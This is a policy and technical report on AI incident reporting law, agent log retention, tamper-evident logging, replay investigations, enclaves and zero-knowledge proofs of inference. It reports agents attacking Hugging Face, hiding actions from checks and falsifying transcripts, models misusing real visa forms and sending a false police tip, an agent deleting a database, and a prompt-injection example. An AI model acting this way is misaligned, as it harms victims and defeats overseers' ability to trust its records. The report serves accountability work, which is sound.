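California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too.

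The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. That isn't enough information to determine who was at fault. Californians can't use the state's public records law to get the reports, but the office must publish anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027.

SB 53 has a more detailed redaction rule, but it covers different documents. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and any developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a transparency report. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as they can without revealing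 what they removed, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

This is a sensible rule, and METR's report on OpenAI shows how it might work for an incident. The report tells readers that OpenAI removed token budgets and some context about training, so they can judge roughly what they are missing. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish incident reports. It also doesn't require them to keep agents' transcripts, so a company can follow the five-year rule for its safety framework without keeping its agents' logs.

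New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's approach to redactions but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the act sets up an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Even a modest model can do a lot of damage if it has access to a company's servers, and Matias and Zhang argue that rules based on computing power miss many of the risks from agents, which depend more on an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and where it works.

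Matias and Zhang also want reporting duties to cover everyone involved in deploying a model, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what its customers' agents do. The PocketOS case supports this even though Anthropic hosts its models. Cursor wrote the agent's scaffold and may have the fullest record of the run, but neither state's law would require it to report merely because it built a product on Anthropic's model.

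### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

According to GovAI, California officials said that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had explained in July why the law might not apply. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the financial loss was limited.

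The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts even if it causes no harm, but only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might satisfy the first two conditions. When they wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The test was meant to measure hacking skills, apparently not whether agents would attack a real company. The catastrophe condition seemed hardest to meet, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do, and this attack did not come close to causing mass casualties.

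METR's findings in August strengthened the case for reporting. The agents had often tried to hide their actions from automated checks, and some had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A reasonable official could also see hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorised attack as evidence of increased catastrophic risk. But the wording also allows the opposite view, so the officials' conclusion seems defensible.

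The more serious problem is that OpenAI would have had to decide within 15 days whether the incident qualified, but the evidence about concealment came from an investigation that ended in mid-August, almost a month after OpenAI's staff linked its agents to the attack. Arnold and Llerena make the same criticism more generally, arguing that a developer may need to investigate deception and risk before it knows whether it has to report, even though reporting is meant to uncover them. They suggest requiring a brief notice first, and a fuller report after the developer has dealt with the incident or when officials ask for one.

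### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

In October, the US government began asking for much broader reporting. Anthropic had discovered in late September that models it was testing had misused several outside systems. One model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, the first in May and the other 19 in August, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of the applications.

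On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI) responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and called this "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand the task force's first "action". The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but cites no law requiring disclosure. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement also doesn't explain how the government would enforce the demand.

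The task force told Anthropic to be fully transparent with both "the entities involved and the public". This matters because neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's incident rules require a developer to tell the victim. The State Department had little reason to ask for the model's transcript until Anthropic told it that a model had filled in the forms.

The task force held its first formal meeting the following week. According to Hoefer, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to work out how companies should report breaches and other incidents to the government. The next day, three agencies published voluntary advice on managing such incidents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

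NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" much more broadly than California defines a critical safety incident. One occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and nobody outside the company has to be harmed. The advice also covers near misses that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The attack on Hugging Face and the visa applications both easily fit the main definition.

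This fills a gap in the existing federal definitions of a security incident. Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that those definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to a summary by the Technology Policy Institute (2026). The definitions cover threats to information or computer systems, and violations of security policy. In the visa case, the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore treat the AI system as the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target.

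Records are essential for deciding whether an agent's action was "uninstructed." If an attacker plants text that tells an agent to copy private files, the agencies treat the copying as instructed, so they don't count the agent as the primary cause of a control incident. An investigator who sees only the agent's actions can't tell whether it followed planted text or copied the files on its own initiative. The agent's full inputs would often show which happened, but the company that classifies the incident may be the only one that has them.

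The fifth of the ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. According to Hoefer's summary of the advice, companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. Other practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision, but say the advice may also apply to deployers. If Cursor followed the advice, PocketOS would have a much better chance of finding out why the agent deleted its database.

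The timing of Anthropic's discoveries shows why companies need to keep logs for longer than a month. The visa application from May was more than four months old when Anthropic found it. A six-month rule would have preserved an agent's transcript from that day, but the 30-day default that Anthropic applies to many customers' data would not. Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, like California's, would not have shortened the two months before anyone noticed the tip.

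### Who can challenge a redaction?

The regimes differ most in what they do for people outside the company and the government.

| Rules | Must the evidence exist? | Which outsiders can see it? | Who can challenge a redaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Yes, logs for at least six months | National authorities, on request | The authorities, by demanding the full version |
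| AI Act and code of practice, most capable models | Incident documentation for five years, if the developer signed the code | AI Office | The Commission, by demanding more information |
| SB 53 | Only the unredacted information behind published documents, for five years | State officials, who receive a short incident report | The attorney general, by suing |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | State officials | The attorney general, by suing |
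| US federal practices | No, the agencies only recommend it | Whoever the company tells | Nobody |

None of these rules gives the victim of an incident a right to see the record or dispute a redaction. Under the EU's general law on access to documents, a European can ask the Commission for a document it holds and go to court if it refuses. But that law protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and Article 78 gives the Commission another reason to refuse. In California, a reader who thinks a company has redacted too much can complain to the attorney general, but SB 53 provides no procedure to make the company answer.

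NHTSA's crash-reporting order is stricter, because NHTSA receives the full narrative and can reject a carmaker's reasons for redacting it. California could adopt the same procedure for AI incidents with little burden on developers, because the state would still decide what to publish. It would first have to require longer reports, since the current ones are too short to need redacting.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

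GovAI's September 2026 brief was partly a response to the Hugging Face incident. It makes seven recommendations to policymakers in US states and the EU:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable agent attribution.
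5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbour arrangements that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendation on preserving data would address the largest gap in the current rules. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that developers' own tests are a good place to start. Full logs contain private information, and some customers pay for contracts under which the developer stores nothing, but these objections are much weaker for tests, which usually involve no customer. Storage is hardly an obstacle either. All 1,300 or so transcripts from the Hugging Face incident would fit on a cheap memory stick, although a developer would have to keep many uneventful runs to be sure of having the important ones.

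Trade secrets are a better objection here, because tests often involve unreleased models and raw reasoning. But a duty to preserve a transcript only prevents the developer from deleting it before someone has decided who may see it, and doesn't require the developer to show it to anyone.

Agent attribution means tracing an action to the agent that took it and the company that ran the agent. Without this, a victim may not know whose records to request. Philadelphia's police received what looked like an ordinary tip, and Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI's staff realised that their agents were responsible. Agents could identify themselves to the websites they use. This would help with honest mistakes like the visa applications, but an agent that has escaped its restrictions might stop doing so. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending any network access that agents need through a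 monitored gateway. An agent would find it harder to avoid the gateway's log, though OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a server meant only to supply software packages.

The case for independent investigations is also strong. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require one, so the AI Office can receive a detailed report that the developer wrote about itself. METR's work at OpenAI suggests that an outside investigator would find things missing from the evidence the developer first selected. The practical difficulty is finding enough qualified investigators, especially if near misses count as incidents. Matias and Zhang add that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and researchers don't yet have reliable ways to prevent this.

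Companies' fear of lawsuits is probably the hardest objection to answer. A candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects its report to be used against it may investigate less thoroughly or write less down. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If rules require a company to report what its assessments find but set no minimum standard for them, the company has a reason to do them badly or not at all.

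GovAI's safe harbour could reduce that fear if it protected the analysis but not the underlying facts, as the American rules for air accident reports do. If it also covered the transcripts and other logs, a developer could keep evidence from a victim by attaching it to a report.

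## How can an agent's log be shown to be complete and unaltered?

A duty to keep logs does little good if a company or its agent can change them unnoticed. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts, and the first set that METR received covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Cryptography can reveal, with little computation, changes made after an entry is written. It is much less effective at revealing missing entries, which are usually found only through someone else's records.

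### What companies log, and for how long

Many companies monitor their agents with OpenTelemetry, the standard that Zhu and Pu used in their experiments. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start and end times and labelled details. A span for one model call can sit inside a longer span for the agent's whole run. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a model call's span is named after the operation and the model. Other standard fields include the number of input tokens, according to the monitoring company OpenObserve.

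Software that follows the conventions records the text of prompts and completions only if someone turns this on, as the database company Greptime (2026) explains. A default trace of the PocketOS run could therefore show every call to Claude, and how long each took, without showing the command that deleted the database. The conventions are also still in "Development" status. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing software should keep using its older version of them by default, so two companies' logs of the same run may not use the same field names.

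The model's provider may have a fuller copy, but not for long. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a 30-day limit for API inputs and outputs. Anthropic's newer *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which require 30-day retention. Both can be true if 30 days is an upper limit. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default.

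Agent products can have different rules for keeping transcripts. Anthropic keeps transcripts from its hosted agent service until the customer deletes them. For organisations whose staff run Claude Code on their own machines, it stores session transcripts for six years by default. A victim's chances of obtaining a transcript may therefore depend on which product the deployer bought.

Anthropic's zero-retention contracts normally bar it from storing prompts or responses, but it may still keep flagged exchanges, and it does keep the results of its automated safety checks. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse of its most advanced models without retaining business customers' data.

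A zero-retention contract with the model provider can leave the deployer with the only full copy of a run. If Cursor had such a contract with Anthropic, nobody could check Cursor's transcript against Anthropic's. A provider could reduce this problem by keeping a short fingerprint of each exchange instead of the text. Anthropic already keeps fingerprints briefly for one feature offered under zero retention, to compare one request with the next.

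### Fingerprinting four entries

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. Changing a single character of the input gives a completely different fingerprint. No one knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, or to recover an input from its fingerprint except by guessing.

Suppose that Cursor's log of the PocketOS run had only four entries:

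| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| e₁ | System prompt and user's request |
| e₂ | File containing the access token |
| e₃ | Command that deleted the volume |
| e₄ | Railway's reply, either "success" or "error" |

Cursor is willing to disclose e₃ but not the others. In the formulas below, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data.

**Hash each entry.** The logger picks a fresh random number rᵢ, called a salt, and computes

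dᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ eᵢ)

**Chain the hashes.** For each entry, the logger writes a short record containing the entry's number, its fingerprint and the fingerprint of the previous record:

bᵢ = (i, dᵢ, H(bᵢ₋₁))

The first record has a zero in its last field. If someone later edits e₂, then d₂ and b₂ change, and b₂ no longer matches the fingerprint stored in b₃. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite every later record.

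**Build a Merkle tree.** The logger hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

Lᵢ = H(0 ‖ bᵢ)

N₁₂ = H(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂) and N₃₄ = H(1 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)

M = H(1 ‖ N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)

M is called the root. The 0 and 1 at the front prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry. Software documentation on docs.rs describes this precaution for Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates.

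Cursor sends the root, M, to an outside party, which records when it arrived. M is only 32 bytes long and commits Cursor to all four entries without revealing any of them.

To disclose the third entry, Cursor gives PocketOS e₃, r₃, b₃, L₄ and N₁₂. PocketOS computes H(r₃ ‖ e₃) and checks that it matches the fingerprint in b₃. It then hashes b₃ to get L₃, combines L₃ with L₄ to get N₃₄, and combines N₃₄ with N₁₂. If the result matches the lodged M, e₃ is the command that Cursor committed to. PocketOS sees only fingerprints of the other three entries.

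Doubling the number of entries adds only one fingerprint to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was 3 KB.

The salt protects entries that are easy to guess. Without it, PocketOS could work out e₄ from the proof for e₃. PocketOS has b₃, so it could build the fourth record once with "success" and once with "error" and see which version produced L₄. A six-digit customer number would take at most a million guesses, which a laptop could make in about a second. Even a long entry is guessable if the reader knows all of it except a name. With a random 128-bit salt, the reader would have to guess the salt as well, which is not feasible.

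*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format, replaces the parameters of a tool call with their plain SHA-256 hash. This would hide a long, unpredictable prompt but not a short, standard command, which someone could identify by hashing likely commands and comparing the results.

### Where to lodge the root, and what it costs

The outside party could be a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a recorder that puts its roots on a blockchain (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). They argue that only a blockchain works without the parties agreeing in advance whom to trust. But they accept that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper for companies that can agree on one. Cursor and its customers could name one in their existing contract, so a blockchain seems unnecessary here.

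The recorder closes a batch after a set number of events and links each batch's root Mₜ to the one before:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The outside party receives only Rₜ, and a missing batch breaks the sequence. Whoever controls the logger can rewrite the whole batch until Rₜ arrives. With 100 events to a batch and one event a second, they have 100 seconds to do so, which is longer than the nine seconds the PocketOS deletion took.

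In tests on synthetic logs, the full recorder detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry. A hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry existed to expose them. Only a lodged root could reveal that a company had shown different versions of its log to different people.

These protections add little computing time, storage or expense. A typical event took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes to record, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that recording the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If each of the 1,300 or so transcripts from the Hugging Face incident had a thousand steps, as guessed earlier, protecting all of them would have added about 35 seconds of computing time, 300 megabytes of storage and $30 in fees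 on the cheaper network. Small devices can also protect their logs. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports processing over 130,000 entries a second in under 5 megabytes of memory.

### Redactions that a judge can check

Cursor could use the same method to publish a redacted log. It would release all four records b₁ to b₄ but black out the text of e₁. Readers would see that Cursor had removed the content of the first entry. A judge could later require Cursor to produce e₁ and its salt r₁ under a protective order. The judge could then check that H(r₁ ‖ e₁) equals the published d₁. If Cursor had changed a word of the system prompt in the meantime, the two values would differ.

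Whoever runs the logger has to decide how finely to divide the log before hashing it, because a hash can be checked only against the complete text it was computed from. If each field or sentence has its own hash, a company can withhold a token budget and disclose the rest of the line. If METR's report had included a hash of the original text beside each paraphrase, a later investigator could have confirmed which passage was being paraphrased and judged whether the paraphrase was fair.

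A developer that hides its model's chain of thought from customers could also return a salted fingerprint of the raw text with each response. Sharif's format has an optional field for a fingerprint of the reasoning, but without a salt. If a court later ordered Anthropic to produce the reasoning from the PocketOS run, PocketOS could use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic had not edited it since the day of the deletion. A rival would learn nothing from the fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder, partly because of intellectual property and because providers may forbid customers to log it. A fingerprint supplied by the developer would largely avoid both problems.

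Sometimes a company has to erase a record, for example to comply with privacy law. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, erases the record's content but keeps its row, marks it as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The chain can still be verified because it was built from hashes of the content. In Sharif's format, the chain covers the whole record, so replacing a record breaks the link to the next one unless the replacement carries the old record's hash. A reader can't recompute that hash from what is left, so they can't tell whether the company also changed the time or the type of action.

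In either design, nobody can show what the text was once every copy is gone. A fingerprint that lasts for years is of little use to PocketOS if the transcript it was made from was gone after 30 days.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor can receive the keys to, say, three entries out of a thousand. But these keys all derive from a single batch key, and anyone who obtains it can read the whole batch. A court should therefore order disclosure of the keys to particular entries.

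### What an intact log can leave out

A commitment proves that a record has not changed since the commitment was made, but the record may have been false or incomplete from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by altering the scaffold of aider, a coding agent. The altered scaffold left the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The scaffold's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

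Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply without logging the reply or the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those logs showed that calls were missing. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

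*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a proof that better cryptography can't reveal an action left out of the log. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sends two emails, both approved. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any test that reads only the log must give the same answer for both, even though the claim is false in the second. Signatures and lodged roots don't help, because they protect only what was logged.

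A mail gateway that the agent doesn't control could reveal an email missing from the log. In Zhao's worked example, a signed log contains three emails and passes every check, but the gateway has recorded four. This doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth, since a person may have used the same account, but it shows an investigator where to look. Zhao also points out that the company's claim that every email was approved is easier to disprove than to confirm. One email shown to lack approval disproves it, while confirming it takes a record in which any unapproved email would have appeared.

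Commitments are more useful when a company has recorded something but not handed it over. If OpenAI had committed to a numbered list of its test runs as they finished, METR would have known on its first visit how many transcripts it had not received. The list would not have shown which of those transcripts concerned Hugging Face, so METR would still have needed the message board to estimate how much of the attack was missing.

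### A second record

The logger has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, and preferably outside the scaffold too. Dai and colleagues put theirs in two places. One part recorded everything that passed between the scaffold and the model, and the other recorded the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They then compared this second record with the scaffold's log to find anything that appeared in only one of them.

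On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the unaltered logs. In an earlier test, AI models that read only the scaffold's log either missed about half of the alterations or caught most of them while flagging 42% of the unaltered logs. Dai and colleagues then gave an AI model the rules and asked it to write additions that would escape detection. All 35 additions that reused a genuine sentence from the log went undetected. After a one-line correction, the comparison caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

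Recording only the model's traffic would not have revealed every alteration. In another experiment, the scaffold changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the false result appeared in both the traffic and the log. The other part of the logger had recorded the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened.

The setup works only if the agent has no way out that bypasses the logger, and OpenAI's agents found one. Whoever operates the logger could also rewrite its record. To test for this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in those runs, and every copy matched the log exactly. This check would have been impossible under a zero-retention contract, because the provider would have kept no copies.

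Railway's log could serve as a second record of the commands in the PocketOS case, but Zhao's proof assumes that the second writer is accurate, and Railway is a party to the dispute. If Cursor and Railway had both lodged roots before the dispute began, neither could have adjusted its log to fit the other's. Where the logs agreed, they would be strong evidence, because each company had a reason to contradict the other. Railway's log couldn't show how the agent found the token, because that happened before the agent contacted Railway. Anthropic received the file's contents in the model's input, so its copy could show this, if it kept one.

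### From the ethical black box to draft standards

In 2017, before today's agents, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, equivalent to a flight data recorder. It would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out why the robot had caused an accident.

Newer proposals deal with software agents, which can sometimes access their own logs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that evidence should not depend only on records inside an environment the agents can influence. It proposes storing records of selected critical events outside that environment.

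Several other designs are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) has the user, the agent and each outside service keep their own records, linked by shared identifiers. In its example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's, and the traveller gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Linked records would show which agent made the mistake. Under the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs each entry, so an agent can't forge its own. Sharif's draft requires high-risk systems to log the decision to allow an action before the agent changes anything outside itself, which makes it harder to invent an approval afterwards.

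Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. An IETF working group has adopted one called AIMS, which requires tamper-evident logs. According to Zhao, however, its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log of the PocketOS run that met this minimum could show that the agent deleted a volume without showing which one. Zhao wants those details added, and wants guidance to require a named second writer for every kind of consequential action. Both changes would help investigators more than stronger tamper protection for the existing fields.

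Formal standards are further along. By September 2026, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft, and a European standard, EN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The German standards body VDE says EN 18229-1 is meant to support the AI Act and covers how to choose which events to log. The European standard could therefore settle whether a high-risk agent's log must contain the text of its commands or only their names and times.

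## Can outsiders test or verify a model without seeing its weights?

Even when a log passes every check, the parties may disagree about which model produced the recorded output. For instance, a customer who paid for Claude Opus 4.6 may suspect that an intermediary sent the request to a cheaper model. The parties may also disagree about why the model acted as it did, which an investigator can study by replay, meaning rerunning the model with a changed input. The developer can keep its weights secret in both cases, but the two questions need different methods.

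### Replaying an incident with the hostile text removed

Suppose an office agent reads a stranger's email containing hidden instructions to send a client list to an outside address, and then sends it. The user had also vaguely asked the agent to share the latest figures with partners, which might have led to the same mistake without any attacker. An investigator has the agent's full inputs and wants to know whether the email or the user's request caused the agent to send the list.

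The investigator first runs the model many times on the original inputs, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In this invented example, the agent sends the list in 60 of 200 runs. The investigator then deletes only the hidden instructions from the email and runs the model another 200 times. If the agent sends the list only twice, the hidden text was the main cause. If it sends the list 55 times, the vague request was probably enough by itself. Even if it never sends the list, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of runs.

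Each run has to restart from the point where the agent read the email, because by the time it sent the list, it may have written a plan that repeated the attacker's instructions. Deleting the instructions from the email would leave that plan in place. After the restart, the agent may make tool calls that it never made in the real incident, so there are no recorded replies to them. The investigator therefore needs simulated tools, which also stop the agent from sending real emails. The model may behave differently if it detects the simulation, and this is hard to rule out.

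An investigator could replay the PocketOS case after removing the access token from the file where the agent found it, giving the model a more prominent rule against destructive commands, or adding a reply from Railway saying that the volume held live data. Each change tests whether one company could have prevented the deletion through something it controlled. More than one change might have prevented it, and then the investigator could not tell from the replays which company was at fault.

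Replay is most useful when the investigator already has an explanation to test. Once Chen and colleagues' AI investigator had the full records, rerunning failed systems barely helped it find the faulty step.

### Why a second run may not match the first

To repeat a run exactly, an investigator needs the same settings and the same seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

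The hardware can also change the result, because computers round as they add, which makes the order of the additions matter. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. An AI server handles many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model produces when two tokens have almost equal scores, and every later token may then be different.

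Developers can prevent this, but doing so can slow processing. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, lost about 20% of its processing speed when it did so in 2025. On the forum LessWrong, *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* argues that identical results are already normal as long as the setup stays fixed, and that DeepSeek V4's code produces identical results even when the number of simultaneous requests varies. An investigator would still have to recreate the setup from the day of the incident, including the software version.

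Rounding differences matter a lot when someone reruns a model to prove that it produced a particular output, because a mismatch could come from either a different model or different rounding. They matter little for the client list, since the investigator compares rates over hundreds of runs.

### Secure enclaves

A developer may not want outsiders to have free use of an unreleased model, and an investigator may not want the developer to watch the tests. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can address both concerns. It is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Some of NVIDIA's AI chips have a similar mode, so large models can run this way too.

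When the enclave starts, the hardware signs a certificate identifying the running code. This is called attestation. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that an outsider can compare the certificate with fingerprints published for the source code. For a replay, the developer and the investigator would first read and agree on the program. The developer would then send the encrypted weights, and the investigator would send the encrypted transcript and the altered inputs. Each would release its decryption key only after checking the certificate.

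The agreed program also controls what information is released. In the client list example, it could report only whether the agent sent the list in each run. The yes-or-no answers from 400 runs would fit into 50 bytes, far too little to hold 500 gigabytes of weights. If the investigator needs to read the model's reasoning, the program could release passages up to an agreed length.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that runs safety tests inside a secure enclave, so the auditor doesn't see the model's weights and the developer doesn't see the test questions. The prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published, so no secret weights were at risk. Benchmarks also consist of fixed questions, while replaying an agent's run would require putting the scaffold and simulated tools inside the enclave too, which would give both sides much more code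 to inspect.

Speed is not a serious obstacle. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 chip slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for the largest models.

AI companies are interested in enclaves for their own reasons. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists the security of its model weights as one of two main reasons for developing enclaves. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, in which customers' prompts stay encrypted until they reach an enclave. If companies start to serve customers this way, they could keep the certificates in public logs, and an investigator could look up what was running on the day of an incident. A certificate that covered the weights as well as the code would also identify the model, with almost no extra work.

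With an enclave, outsiders have to trust the chipmaker and the agreed code instead of the developer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break the hardware's protection, often with physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it runs its own servers. A neutral host would therefore be better for the most contentious tests.

Services built on enclaves can also have security problems. Miller describes how HD Moore, a security researcher, planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. Three providers are too few to show that enclaves are less safe than ordinary servers, but a valid certificate is clearly not enough to show that a service is secure.

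### Proving that an answer follows from hidden weights

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. To prove which model produced an answer, the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, the same kind of fingerprint that can fix the contents of a log. Call the commitment C, the input x and the output y. The provider then proves this statement:

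There are weights W such that C is the commitment to W, and running the model with W on x gives y.

The checker receives C, x, y and the proof, but not W. If the provider had used other weights, it would have no practical way to make a proof that the checker accepts.

Checking can be much faster than running the model because a random test can catch an error anywhere in a large calculation. A simple example, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, checks whether a matrix C′ really is the product of two matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

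A(Br) = C′r

If C′ is wrong in even one place, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as r comes from a large enough range of numbers. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, while multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes 69 billion. Zero-knowledge systems combine random tests with methods that hide the matrices, and must also cover rounding and the model's other operations.

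Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs of a model's runs were far too slow to produce. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. NANOZK proves each layer of a model separately, and DeepProve covers every token of a reply. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a design meant to handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, with proofs that stay the same size regardless of the model's size. Another 2025 preprint, cited in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, reports 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights on one processor core, or nearly two days for a thousand tokens.

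### What FlashProve proves

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says FlashProve is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, and FlashProve saves work by proving only the part that ran.

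The provider commits to the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). To prove a request, the provider repeats the calculation from a complete record, and the software produces a proof of about 19 megabytes. Checking the proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor, or 21 seconds on a single thread.

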